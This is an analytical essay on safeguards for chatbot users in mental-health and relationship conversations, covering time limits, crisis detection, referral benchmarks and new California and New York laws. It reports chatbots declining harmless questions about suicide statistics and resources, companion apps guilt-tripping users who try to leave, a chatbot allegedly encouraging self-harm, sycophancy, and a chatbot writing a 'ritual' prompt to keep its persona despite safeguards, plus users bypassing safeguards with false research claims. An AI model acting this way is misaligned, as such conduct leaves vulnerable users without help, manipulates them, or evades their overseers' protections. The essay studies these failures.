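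Sleep may be the best reason for a limit in such cases. OpenAI gives the example of a user who has not slept for two nights and feels invincible enough to drive around the clock. This person needs rest more than a good reply, and quiet hours at least remove one reason to stay awake. Two of the psychiatrists among Dohnány and colleagues report similar dynamics between chatbots and their own patients with emerging psychosis or mania. However, quiet hours are part of OpenAI's controls for teenagers, and an adult in a manic state is unlikely to turn on a similar limit.

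### California's limits for children

California set fixed limits when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. The law is also called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the law.

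National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* describes the default settings that a California law requires for children. Companies that let children use their companion chatbots must limit each child to one hour of continuous use and two hours a day. They must also turn off push notifications and memory between conversations, though the memory rule has some exceptions for those aged 16 and over. Only a parent or guardian with a linked account can change these settings, so the limits stay in place for a teenager whose parents never link an account. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and most of its requirements, including the time limits, apply from 1 July.

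The law defines companion chatbots as systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, therefore expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots, although it exempts customer service bots, certain video game characters and stand-alone voice assistants. If ChatGPT is covered, a pupil could use up the day's allowance by revising with it for two hours.

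The limits could also affect adults. A company must either determine each user's age or apply the child protections to everyone. If it applies them to everyone, it can't lift the limits for a user until it actually knows that the user isn't a child. An adult who refuses to prove their age could then get the same two-hour limit as a 13-year-old. A company that identifies children and shuts them out avoids the time limits and most other duties, so excluding children may cost less.

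The June draft of the law limited a child to one hour on a *single conversation*, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). The final law limits *continuous use* instead. The draft would have kept each conversation fairly short, at least if the company did not let the child resume it the next day. Under the final law, a child can presumably take a break and return to the same conversation. The final wording is sensible if the aim is to get children away from the screen, but it does less than the draft to stop conversations from growing so long that the safeguards become unreliable.

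### When the session ends at the wrong moment

The most serious objection to a forced limit is that it could cut someone off in a crisis. Families are most likely to block ChatGPT at night, when friends are asleep and therapists are unavailable. A teenager who has just written for the first time that they want to die may take a locked screen as another rejection. A reminder that users can dismiss carries less risk, but asking whether this is a good time for a break would still be a terrible reply to such a message.

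Developers could exempt users in distress by suspending the time limit when their system detects a crisis and resuming it later. This depends on accurate detection, which may be least reliable in the long conversations where the limit applies. Users might also learn that they can keep the chatbot available by saying they feel desperate. And if the heaviest users are often the most distressed, a broad exemption would remove the limit for many of the people it was supposed to help.

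A narrower exemption seems better, in which the chatbot stays available long enough to put the person in touch with someone, then ends the session. Otherwise they might be locked out before reaching anyone. California's law already requires something similar alongside the time limits. If a company determines a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm exists, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. OpenAI was also considering one-click messages to friends or relatives, with suggested wording to make the first step less daunting, though a crisis line may be the only option for someone with nobody to contact.

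Users can also move to another service. The California limits apply to each company separately, so a child with accounts on three chatbots could presumably spend six hours a day with them. The second and third may have weaker safeguards than the first. Still, some people won't bother to switch, and a companion that remembers months of conversation is harder to replace than a search tool. Attachment to a companion makes a limit more effective, but also more painful for the user.

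People also learn to dismiss reminders. Someone who has clicked "Keep chatting" every evening for a month probably no longer reads the message. A developer could vary the wording, ask what the user had planned to do that evening, or make the pause last a few minutes so that people can't continue automatically. OpenAI could easily test these changes, since it already controls when the reminder appears and can see whether people keep chatting.

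A time limit can also distract from what the chatbot writes. An analysis prepared for the California Legislature describes a 17-year-old Texan with autism who became more and more isolated after growing attached to a chatbot. His parents worried about the time he spent with it and tried to restrict his use. The chatbot had allegedly encouraged him to cut himself. If that is true, a limit of even ten minutes a day would still have exposed him to harm.

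### Making it easier to leave

Many users try to stop on their own, but De Freitas and colleagues found in 2025 that companion apps often respond to a goodbye with an emotional appeal, for instance by making the user feel guilty about leaving. According to the analysis for the California Legislature, tactics that draw lonely people back into conversation can amount to emotional manipulation and deepen their dependence.

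This finding supports regulating a chatbot's design instead of the user's time. Someone who writes "goodnight" has already decided to stop, so banning messages that plead with them to stay doesn't deprive them of anything they wanted. The ban doesn't require the company to know their age, and it can't cut them off in a crisis. But a time limit overrides the wishes of people who want to continue, including those who benefit from the conversation. Break reminders are also harder to act on if the app can send messages begging users to stay.

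California's law sets time limits and requires companies to take reasonable measures to prevent their chatbots from discouraging breaks or suggesting that a child needs to return frequently. These rules protect only children, but the argument for them applies just as well to adults.

Developers may be reluctant to make it easier for users to end a chat. OpenAI says that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked, but in the same post it says it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and hopes that satisfied users will subscribe. The Decoder reports that a leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 described "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT. People may return often because an assistant is useful, so frequent use is not evidence of dependence. But a company that counts returning users as a success has a reason to keep its break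 reminders easy to dismiss.

A ban on emotional appeals to keep users chatting would do little for people who never try to leave, such as someone who talks to an agreeable chatbot until three in the morning because nobody else listens.

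## How well do safeguards inside the conversation work?

Unlike time limits, guardrails respond to what the user writes, so they can leave most conversations unchanged. But they have to detect the few conversations that need them, and the chatbot then has to respond in a way that helps the user.

### From a message to an alert

Developers can train the model that writes the replies to recognise warning signs. They can also use a separate program, called a classifier, to scan the conversation for signs of risk. On Claude's website, Anthropic uses a small AI model to flag possible suicidal thoughts, as well as fiction about suicide or self-harm. Under Anthropic's written protocol, its detection systems should also detect users asking how to help someone else in distress.

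The chatbot's reply then changes. Anthropic and OpenAI train their models to respond with empathy and point the user towards people who can help. OpenAI may also switch models. In September 2025, it announced that it would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering (*Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, 2025). Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch is temporary and happens message by message, and that ChatGPT says which model is active when asked (quoted in Willison, 2025). A user who doesn't ask may notice only a change in tone.

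The user may also see a helpline card. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that a detection system separate from Claude triggers the card, which can link to helplines and to a tool for writing a safety plan. The plan lists a person's warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. Users can dismiss the card for about two hours. Google's chatbot, Gemini, has a card that lets users call, text or chat with a crisis line at one touch, but this option stays visible for the rest of the conversation, according to Bell and Richardson (2026) in *An update on our mental health work*.

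Finally, the company may tell somebody else. OpenAI already alerted parents with linked accounts when a teenager showed signs of acute distress. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) extends this to adults who choose it:

1. The user names one adult in the settings, who has a week to accept.
2. If an automated system detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also suggests ways for the user to start the conversation themselves.
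3. A small team of trained people reviews the case, and OpenAI aims to do this within an hour.
4. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up and encouraging them to check in. The message includes no details of the chat.

Chatbot companies do not seem to call the police about self-harm. As of February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that did so, or that connected users directly to a human supporter (*AI and Suicide Prevention*, a 2026 report for the non-profit Partnership on AI). OpenAI said in 2025 that it might tell the police about imminent threats to other people, but that it was not referring self-harm cases to them, out of respect for users' privacy.

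### OpenAI's figures and who graded them

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users need such safeguards. Of every million people who use ChatGPT in a given week, about 700 show possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 1,500 write something that explicitly indicates potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 1,500 show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some users in more than one group.

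These figures are based on what people write, so they exclude anyone who plans suicide without telling ChatGPT. OpenAI also warns that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the results significantly.

OpenAI said that an update to GPT-5 in October 2025 had reduced poor responses by 65% to 80%. It supported this with three kinds of evidence:

| Type of conversation | Fall in poor responses in real use (OpenAI's estimate) | Acceptable responses in OpenAI's automated test, before and after | Fall in poor responses compared with GPT-4o (clinicians' ratings) |
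|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 27% → 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% → 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 50% → 97% | 42% |

The clinicians found much less improvement than the automated test measured. On psychosis and mania, the failure rate on the test fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of almost 90%, while the clinicians found 39% fewer poor responses. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the test results were for the update and the previous GPT-5, while the clinicians compared the update with the older GPT-4o. OpenAI also used the same written guidelines to train the model and to grade it automatically, so training may have improved the model's automated scores more than it improved clinicians' ratings.

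I would give the clinicians' ratings more weight, but they have weaknesses too. The raters came from a network of physicians and psychologists that advises OpenAI, and some of its members also wrote model answers. The raters agreed on 71% to 77% of responses, whereas two people flipping coins would agree on half. *DistressBench* (2026), a collection of 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, similarly found that clinicians' safety ratings of individual turns were unreliable. If experts often disagree about what makes a good reply, a score of 92% depends partly on which experts' opinions the developer adopted.

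### Why most alerts can be wrong

Even a very accurate detector raises many false alarms when it looks for something rare. Suppose that one million people use a chatbot and 0.15% of them, or 1,500, are at risk of suicide. The detector catches 90% of those at risk and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

1,500 × 0.90 = 1,350 true alerts

998,500 × 0.01 = 9,985 false alerts

1,350 / (1,350 + 9,985) ≈ 12%

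Only about one alert in eight is correct, and the detector still misses 150 people at risk. The error rates are invented, but OpenAI acknowledges the same problem and compares it to testing for a rare disease. False alarms also affect OpenAI's estimates of how many users are at risk. This detector would flag about 1.1% of users, more than seven times the share actually at risk, so OpenAI must either use a detector with far fewer false alarms or correct for them, and it does not explain which it does.

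Whether 12% is good enough depends on what an alert does. If it shows a helpline card, 9,985 people see something they don't need and dismiss it. Anthropic accepts this, saying it would rather offer support unnecessarily than miss someone who could use it. That seems right, provided the chatbot still answers the question. McBain et al. (2025), whose RAND study Saltz and Leibowicz summarise, found that Gemini declined to answer when asked how many people die by suicide in the United States each year. ChatGPT declined to name the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, which a worried friend might ask for.

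If police responded to every alert, nearly nine in ten visits would be to people who were not at risk. Visits to people who were at risk could also do harm. Saltz and Leibowicz heard that emergency intervention can be especially dangerous for minorities at higher risk of police violence, and that some people avoid helplines for fear of being hospitalised against their will.

An alert to a parent falls somewhere in between. A parent who gets a false alarm can simply ask how their child is, but they may also find out about something the child wasn't ready to discuss. This is why it makes sense for a person to review the case first. If reviewers dismissed 95% of the false alerts and kept 90% of the true ones, 499 false and 1,215 true alerts would remain:

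1,215 / (1,215 + 499) ≈ 71%

However, the number of people missed would rise from 150 to 285, and strangers would read the private conversations of more than 11,000 users. The review also takes time. An hour's delay may not matter much if a friend is going to check in that evening, but someone about to act needs a crisis line or emergency services immediately.

### What chatbots do when the user refuses help

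Developers' own tests show that models recognise a crisis more reliably in a single message than over a longer conversation. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that its newest models responded appropriately to about 99% of single messages that showed clear risk. Over several turns, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 78%, up from 56% for the older Opus 4.1. When continuing real conversations that older versions had begun, sometimes badly, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 73%.

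The most recent independent test, *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026), ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, then answered each referral with a refusal such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." The exchange continued until the chatbot stopped recommending outside help or the user had refused ten times. The user then changed the subject to medieval history.

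Every chatbot recommended outside help, almost always in its first reply. After the first refusal, they behaved very differently. The table shows five of the newer ones:

| Chatbot | Still referring after ten refusals | Replies to refusals that asked about safety | Replies to refusals that advised putting means of suicide out of reach | Referred again after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
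| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89% | 5% | 6% | 97% |
| Grok 4.7 | 91% | 11% | 0% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26% | 97% | 65% | 83% |
| ChatGPT's default model | 0% | 98% | 66% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 100% | 29% | 76% |

Nepal and colleagues mainly measure persistence, the number of times a user could refuse a referral to outside help before the chatbot stopped making one. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest score, 0.01 out of 10, and Gemini 3.7 Flash had the highest, 9.94. The measure probably understates Claude's performance, because the script moved on after the first reply without a referral. A chatbot that paused its referrals for one turn to listen therefore got the same score as one that stopped for good. Claude Opus 5.5 kept asking whether the user was safe, and in three-quarters of conversations it raised outside help again later. Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated its referral almost every time but asked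 about safety in only 2% of its replies.

Volunteers who train to help people in a suicidal crisis learn to ask what is stopping the person from getting help and to work on that. A good listener would probably do the same, rather than repeat a phone number ten times or drop the subject for good. Only 2% of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help asked about such barriers. Developers could easily train chatbots to ask questions like "What puts you off calling them?"

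Two other results are worrying. Chatbots that stopped making referrals sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, which could encourage dependence. And in all five cases where the team tested two consecutive versions of a chatbot, the newer one persisted less, with persistence falling by about half in both OpenAI pairs. Nepal and colleagues can't explain the decline, and we don't know whether the older versions led more people to get help. But developers can't assume a newer model is safer in this respect.

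Other independent work also found mixed results. In *K-Bench* (2026), the leading models assessed several kinds of risk consistently, while weaker models often failed to explore risk. Common Sense Media found that Claude offers crisis resources when a user signals self-harm, but can't reliably judge when to inform, listen or refer.

Nepal and colleagues connected to the models directly, without the hidden instructions that companies add to their apps and without helpline banners or alerts to contacts, so their experiment didn't test any company's full safeguards. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) likewise criticizes earlier benchmarks for testing models rather than the companion products built on them. A good banner might make up for a model that stops referring users to help, but we would need tests of the finished apps to find out.

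### Do people follow referrals?

A referral only helps if it leads someone to get support or at least to stay safe. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could count how many people tap a helpline card, but the posts describing their cards do not give this number. Evidence from other services suggests that few people follow such referrals:

- Around 3,800 people a month complete an anonymous self-test for suicidal thoughts on the website of the Dutch suicide helpline. About 70% score high, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline, according to Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*.
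- In Quebec, 1.93% of clicks on search adverts about suicide led to a crisis chat, as *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Suicide.ca, Quebec's Digital Suicide Prevention Strategy Platform* reports. Some of the people who clicked may not have been at risk.
- *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* tested a chatbot built to encourage people to use crisis services. In its follow-up survey, nobody reported having used one. The most common reason, given in 46% of responses, was that they didn't think it would help.

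Referrals from trained people also often fail. In one study covered by the review *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, an American helpline referred callers in crisis to mental health care, and 44% of them went on to use it. That is far better than a website achieves, but these callers had already chosen to ask a person for help.

The most relevant evidence on chatbots comes from *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. About half had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. Nearly all those whose chatbot had suggested professional or crisis help approved of the suggestion, but it had no detectable link with contacting a professional. People whose chatbot had suggested a friend, relative or peer had about twice the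 odds of contacting someone they trusted (odds ratio 2.00).

People who mention a close friend may be more likely both to hear "talk to your friend" and to do it, so the survey can't show that the suggestion caused the contact, or that chatbots should recommend friends instead of helplines. The lack of a link for professional help is also uncertain. Almost nine in ten participants had received that suggestion, which left few people to compare them with, and the data are consistent with anything from a one-third decrease in the odds to an increase of nearly 90%. Most participants were also already in therapy or on medication, so chatbots were often suggesting help they already had.

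The reasons they gave for using AI may be more useful to developers. The most common, chosen by 62%, was not wanting to burden or worry another person. Only 31% said they couldn't afford professional help. A phone number makes help easier to reach, but it doesn't address the fear of being a burden. The chatbot could instead help them write a short message to a friend, as ChatGPT's suggested conversation starters are meant to do. This only works for people who have someone to write to, and 40% said they had nobody they trusted to talk to.

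A developer could go further with a "warm handoff", in which one helper introduces the person directly to the next. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which this worked significantly better than an electronic referral for adolescents with depression or anxiety. A one-touch helpline button makes calling easier, but the user still has to explain everything again to a stranger. A chatbot could help them avoid this by offering to pass on a summary the user has approved.

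### When help feels like rejection

One respondent quoted in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) was frustrated that a chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline". They went to sleep instead of calling. The researchers consider sleep a less desirable outcome than getting help, but still a sign that the immediate danger had eased. When someone has finally told somebody, even a machine, that they want to die, a standard paragraph with a phone number can sound like a request to tell someone else.

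Developers can reduce this problem by having the chatbot continue the conversation after giving the number, and most now seem to do so. In the test by Nepal and colleagues, all but the three most persistent chatbots offered to keep talking in at least 82% of their replies to refusals. The wording and order matter too. Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to rank six possible responses to someone who says they are thinking about killing themselves, and the favourite acknowledged the person before showing standard crisis resources.

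Participants disagreed about immediately connecting the user to a human, which 22% ranked first and 25% ranked last. Those at greatest risk were the least supportive of resources and handoffs. Their preferences don't show what would keep them safe, because a person in crisis may reject the help they need most. But if they dislike a safeguard, they may switch to another chatbot.

### Users who hide what they mean

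Safeguards also give people a reason to hide their distress. One in five participants in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues was afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One, who cared for a husband with Alzheimer's, feared that nobody would look after him if she went into hospital. If users expect a chatbot to report them, they may hide things from it as well.

Some users know how to get around safeguards. The writer Django Ellenhorn, whose essay Saltz and Leibowicz cite, was suicidal when he told a chatbot that he was a student asking for research purposes. In the chat histories that Moore and colleagues collected, one user asked a chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards. The chatbot wrote one, and the user pasted it into several new conversations.

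A system that looks only for certain words is easy to fool. Considering the whole conversation makes this harder, because a user's claim to be a student is less convincing after an hour of despairing messages. OpenAI's safety summaries carry some of this context into later chats. Better detection can't completely solve the problem, because people can always say less, and the more serious the consequences of telling the chatbot, the more reason they have to hold back. This is another argument for alerting other people only when the danger is serious, and for telling users about such alerts beforehand, as Trusted Contact does.

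Better detection also requires companies to examine and store more sensitive information. OpenAI's safety summaries scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in its own tests, so some probably contain mistakes about whether a person is suicidal. OpenAI limits how long it keeps the summaries and how it uses them, and Anthropic says it shares no Claude conversations with helplines. But Saltz and Leibowicz point out that chatbots lack protections equivalent to American health privacy law. In Undark's *AI Chatbots Need Guardrails to Protect Users' Mental Health*, Ranjit Singh and Livia Garofalo propose that companies train on private, high-risk conversations only with explicit consent that users can withdraw. A company could then use a message to help someone in danger without also using it to improve its product.

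Some people at risk will go undetected whatever the developer does. In a November 2025 assessment that Saltz and Leibowicz describe, Common Sense Media found that leading chatbots often missed warning signs that emerged gradually over a conversation. A safeguard that misses some people can still be useful, since they would have received no extra help without it. But a child it misses could be worse off if their parents assume that no alert means their child is safe. A company that offers alerts should tell parents that the alerts will miss some children in danger.

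### Thinking through a break-up without a verdict

Conversations about quarrels need a different kind of safeguard, because there is usually no emergency to detect. In the August 2025 post that introduced break reminders, OpenAI said that when a user asks something like "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT should help them think the decision through by asking questions and weighing pros and cons, rather than give an answer.

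This policy makes sense because the chatbot has heard only one side and the user has to live with the decision. About three-quarters of participants in the British trial by Luettgau and colleagues said they had followed a chatbot's advice, so an overconfident verdict could easily lead a user to end a relationship they would otherwise have repaired.

But a chatbot can push the user towards a verdict without giving one. If someone has spent ten messages describing their boyfriend's faults, a list of pros and cons drawn from those messages will contain mostly cons. Questions can steer the user too. "What would you need to feel safe leaving?" points towards leaving, while "Have you told him how you feel?" points towards talking to him. Cheng and colleagues found that people often take neutral replies as quiet approval, so a user who is already packing may read "only you can decide" as encouragement.

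ChatGPT would be more useful if it pointed out what is missing from the user's account. It might ask what the boyfriend would say about the same evening, or what has changed since the user was last happy with him. It could also say that it can't tell whether his feelings will return. The policy apparently hasn't produced this behaviour consistently, since the OpenAI document leaked in 2026 still described ChatGPT giving firm answers to questions it couldn't answer. OpenAI has not published a test of whether the policy leads to better decisions, or of how often ChatGPT follows it.

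Some users will find this evasive. Someone who has spent two years thinking about leaving a partner may have weighed the decision enough and want a frank opinion. The chatbot can give one on narrower questions, such as whether their reasons are consistent or whether a plan to move out is realistic, without claiming to know how the relationship will turn out.

### When a user describes abuse

A chatbot that declines to judge can fail a user badly when the problem is abuse. Suppose a woman writes that her boyfriend reads her messages, keeps her bank card and pushed her into a door last night, and asks whether she provoked him. If the chatbot answers that every conflict has two sides, it may confirm her fear that she was to blame. A list of pros and cons that puts the push next to his untidiness would be hardly any better.

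The chatbot can say that pushing someone into a door is violence, whatever she had said to him, without deciding whether the relationship can be saved. It can make clear that it is relying on her description, ask whether she is safe now and tell her how to reach a domestic abuse service. As with the helpline card, a false alarm does little harm compared with a missed case. Giving her a phone number she doesn't need because she exaggerated is less harmful than staying neutral about a true account, which may leave her in danger.

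Telling her to leave tonight would be much riskier, even if everything she says is true. Violence can escalate when a victim tries to leave, and she may need money, somewhere to stay and a plan. People who work with victims can ask about these things and help her prepare.

Cases are harder when the user doesn't mention violence. Someone who blames herself may ask only how to stop making her boyfriend angry. A chatbot that immediately offers communication tips misses the warning sign, but she may describe violence if it asks what happens when he gets angry. So OpenAI's instruction to ask questions is valuable here, even though its instruction not to give an answer could do harm if the model applied it too broadly.

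Abusers can also describe themselves as victims. If a controlling man complains that his girlfriend is hiding her phone, a chatbot that calls her "toxic" gives him something to use against her. Statements about specific acts are safer than judgements about a person. For example, the chatbot can say that everyone is entitled to private messages. That answer would help the girlfriend if she asked, and it doesn't support the man's complaint.

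Alerting a user's trusted contact can be especially dangerous in these cases, because the contact may be the abuser. A woman might have named her boyfriend when they were getting on well, or because he insisted. She can remove him in the settings, but if she hasn't, he would learn from OpenAI's message that she had been talking about self-harm, even though it would not show him the chat. A teenager may have confided in ChatGPT because of the parent who would receive the alert. Before notifying anyone, the reviewers should check whether the user has described that person as a threat.

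## Should minors, or therapy as a use, be shut out altogether?

A guardrail only helps if it detects that something is wrong, and it will always miss some users. Exclusion avoids this problem, but the people shut out lose the good replies as well as the bad ones. Some developers and legislators have tried to shut out minors, and others have tried to shut out therapy. The arguments differ because a ban on minors depends on the user's age, while a ban on therapy depends on what the company offers.

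### Character.AI closes its chats to teenagers

Character.AI lets people create chatbots that play celebrities, fictional characters or their own inventions. The best-known case against it concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in 2024. His mother's lawsuit alleged that he felt he had fallen in love with one of the chatbots, and that the company neither told her nor offered help when he expressed suicidal thoughts (Los Angeles Times, *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets*, 2026). Character.AI and Google settled several such lawsuits in early 2026.

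In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. MEXC News' *Character.AI Halts Teen Chats After Tragedies* reports that the company planned to identify minors with its own age-detection models and outside tools. Teenagers could still use the site, but the company replaced their chats with formats such as Stories, in which the user picks characters and a genre and makes choices that shape the plot. Meta took a narrower step in January 2026, suspending teenagers' access to its AI characters but leaving its general assistant open to them, according to The Decoder's *Meta shuts down AI character access for minors*.

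Character.AI's bankruptcy filing in October 2026 doesn't show that a company can't afford to exclude teenagers. According to court papers cited in Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*, the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month because of the cost of computing power and specialist staff. Its chief executive also blamed legal and regulatory problems, which had begun before the ban.

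We know more about what teenagers lost. Business Standard's *How do teens use AI companions?* describes a study of 2,236 posts that 13-to-17-year-olds wrote in Character.AI's official online community between July 2024 and March 2025. Some used "comfort bots" when they were in pain or nervous about a test. Others wrote fiction, including one who wrote a three-book saga. The researchers argue that the ban ended this creative play along with the dangerous conversations. Their sample consists of enthusiasts, though, whose posts can't show whether the product is good for them.

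### New York's list of unsafe features

New York has restricted what chatbots may do with minors instead of barring minors from chatbots. Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) mentions only companions in its title, but it covers any generative AI system that converses with users and adapts its answers, including ChatGPT as well as Character.AI. It exempts customer service, internal business tools, and research or technical assistance, but a research tool qualifies only if it can't respond on other topics. A program that can discuss only algebra might therefore be exempt, but ChatGPT would not be, even for a pupil who uses it only for algebra.

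The law lists 12 kinds of unsafe feature. Some are uncontroversial, such as replies that promote suicide or tell a child to keep the conversations secret. Four matter most for conversations about relationships and mental health:

| What the law forbids | A reply that might break the rule |
|---|---|
| Flattery or sycophancy | "You were completely right to walk out on her." |
| Stating or implying a personal or professional relationship, or a role as an authority figure | "I'm your friend. You can tell me anything." |
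| Emotional questions or comments that go beyond a direct response to the user | "You seem sad today. Is it your dad?" (during chemistry homework) |
| Using personal or health information from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours ago | "Did you make up with Jake after Sunday?" |

The state's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. The original bill also let injured people sue, but the final law does not expressly allow it.

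New York's law doesn't define sycophancy. The original bill, New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), prohibited replies that put flattery or sycophancy "over the user's safety". The final version dropped that condition, so a flattering reply can break the law even if it endangers nobody. In Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection non-profit, asks where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins.

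In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues that one user may find "please" and "thank you" polite while another finds them sycophantic. The example is weak, since few judges would call "please" sycophantic. A harder case is what a chatbot should tell a 13-year-old who shares her first poem, because if sycophancy means praising the poem more than it deserves, somebody has to decide how much praise it deserves.

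The possible fines show why the missing definition matters. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 conversations about relationships with teenagers in New York and is sycophantic in 25% of them, the rate Anthropic found for Claude's relationship conversations. If the attorney general counted each of these as one violation, the maximum penalty would be:

1,000 × 0.25 × $25,000 = $6.25 million

An attorney general is unlikely to demand that much for mild flattery, but companies can't be sure. They may respond by training a less agreeable model, as legislators presumably hope, or by turning minors away. *New York Bans Artificial Intelligence Features For Children* (Stieber, 2026) reports that Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Meta, predicts companies will restrict tutoring tools, homework help, coding assistants and career platforms. Minors could therefore lose access to chatbots that the law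 allows them to use.

### A 15-year-old on Monday and Tuesday

The rules on emotional questions and old information have no exception for safety checks. If a 15-year-old writes that he has cut himself again, the chatbot may still ask whether he is safe, because the question responds directly to his message. It may also give him a crisis line. An older New York law, Article 47, requires AI companions to detect such statements and refer the user to crisis services, according to *Letter Notifies AI Companions About New Safeguards* from the Office of Governor Kathy Hochul, and the new law leaves it in force.

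The boy then asks for help with Spanish verbs. A good listener would check on him again after ten minutes, but doing so is legally risky for the chatbot because his last message was about verbs. The company could argue that checking on him still responds to what he said earlier.

At four on Tuesday afternoon, he opens a new chat and asks which bandages don't show under a thin shirt. Monday's messages make this a warning sign, but the chatbot can't use them, and without them it looks like an ordinary question about first aid. He has been away for 19 hours, but the rule would also apply if he had come back at seven in the morning, because Monday's messages came from an earlier session. The law doesn't define a session, so it is unclear whether the rule would apply if he reopened Monday's conversation.

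OpenAI's safety summaries, short notes that carry signs of risk from one chat to the next, are meant for cases like this. Read literally, the law forbids using them for this boy, but it also forbids replies that facilitate self-harm. A company that obeys the first rule could therefore break the second with Tuesday's answer, because the chatbot would have no record of the earlier signs of risk.

Article 47 probably doesn't solve the problem, because a company can obey both laws by detecting and referring on Monday and then judging Tuesday's message by itself, which leaves a court no conflict to resolve. The company might do better to argue that a separate safety system is not a feature of the companion, or to ask the attorney general to clarify the point in regulations. It can also alert a parent on Monday, because the parent can still remember the warning on Tuesday. And if the boy mentions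 the cutting again himself, the chatbot may use what he says.

There are good reasons to limit a chatbot's memory. A chatbot that asks about people the user mentioned before feels more like a friend, and stored confessions can reach people who would misuse them. But an exception that let companies use old information only to detect and respond to danger would preserve most of this protection. Without that exception, the rule could do the most harm in the kind of case that led legislators to act.

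### How a company finds out who is a minor

Under New York's law, companies may offer the prohibited features only to people they have checked and found not to be minors. Adults who decline the check will therefore get the same restricted chatbot as minors. The Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026) suggests that a company may have a defence if a minor fools an adequate check, because the law defines a "covered minor" as someone the company actually knows is under 18. No court has yet tested this argument.

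Until more detailed rules exist, a company may take a user's word that they are under 18, but not that they are an adult. It must offer at least two ways to check age, and at least one must either work without government ID or keep the user anonymous to the company. It must delete the information immediately after the check unless another law requires the company to keep it.

Checking identity documents is accurate, but some adults have none, and users lose their anonymity. Estimating age from a selfie reveals less about them. Ambrose cites Yoti, a company that sells such software, for a rate of 99.3% among 13-to-17-year-olds. That figure doesn't measure how many adults the software mistakes for teenagers.

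Suppose a service has one million users, 10% of whom are minors. The software identifies 99.3% of the minors but also flags 5% of the adults, a rate invented for this example:

100,000 × 0.993 = 99,300 minors

900,000 × 0.05 = 45,000 adults

45,000 / (99,300 + 45,000) ≈ 31%

Nearly a third of the people flagged as minors would be adults. Those adults could either accept the teenage version or provide more personal information. Excluding minors therefore burdens adults too, including those who most want to keep their conversations private.

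Character.AI's bankruptcy gives reason to worry about what happens to minors' chats. The company planned to auction its assets on 1 December 2026, including the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of which belong to minors. International Business Times UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm* reports that the sale also covered the risk scores the company had given to users it flagged. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* points out that the company's privacy policy said it did not sell personal information for money, but allowed disclosure if the company itself was sold. The attorneys general of 41 states and Washington, D.C., objected. The day before the auction, Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts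 Tuesday* that the $10 million deal put no privacy limits on the buyer.

The sale involves chats rather than age-check data, and New York's deletion rule should prevent a similar sale of selfies and identity documents if companies obey it. But the sale shows that a company's privacy promises may not hold if it collapses, and that Character.AI kept teenagers' old conversations after it stopped them from having new ones.

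ITIF proposes that parents mark a child's device once, so that apps receive a signal that the user is underage. This requires no documents from adults and reveals little about the child. But marking the device is optional, so the proposal would do least for children whose parents pay no attention, and those children may need protection most.

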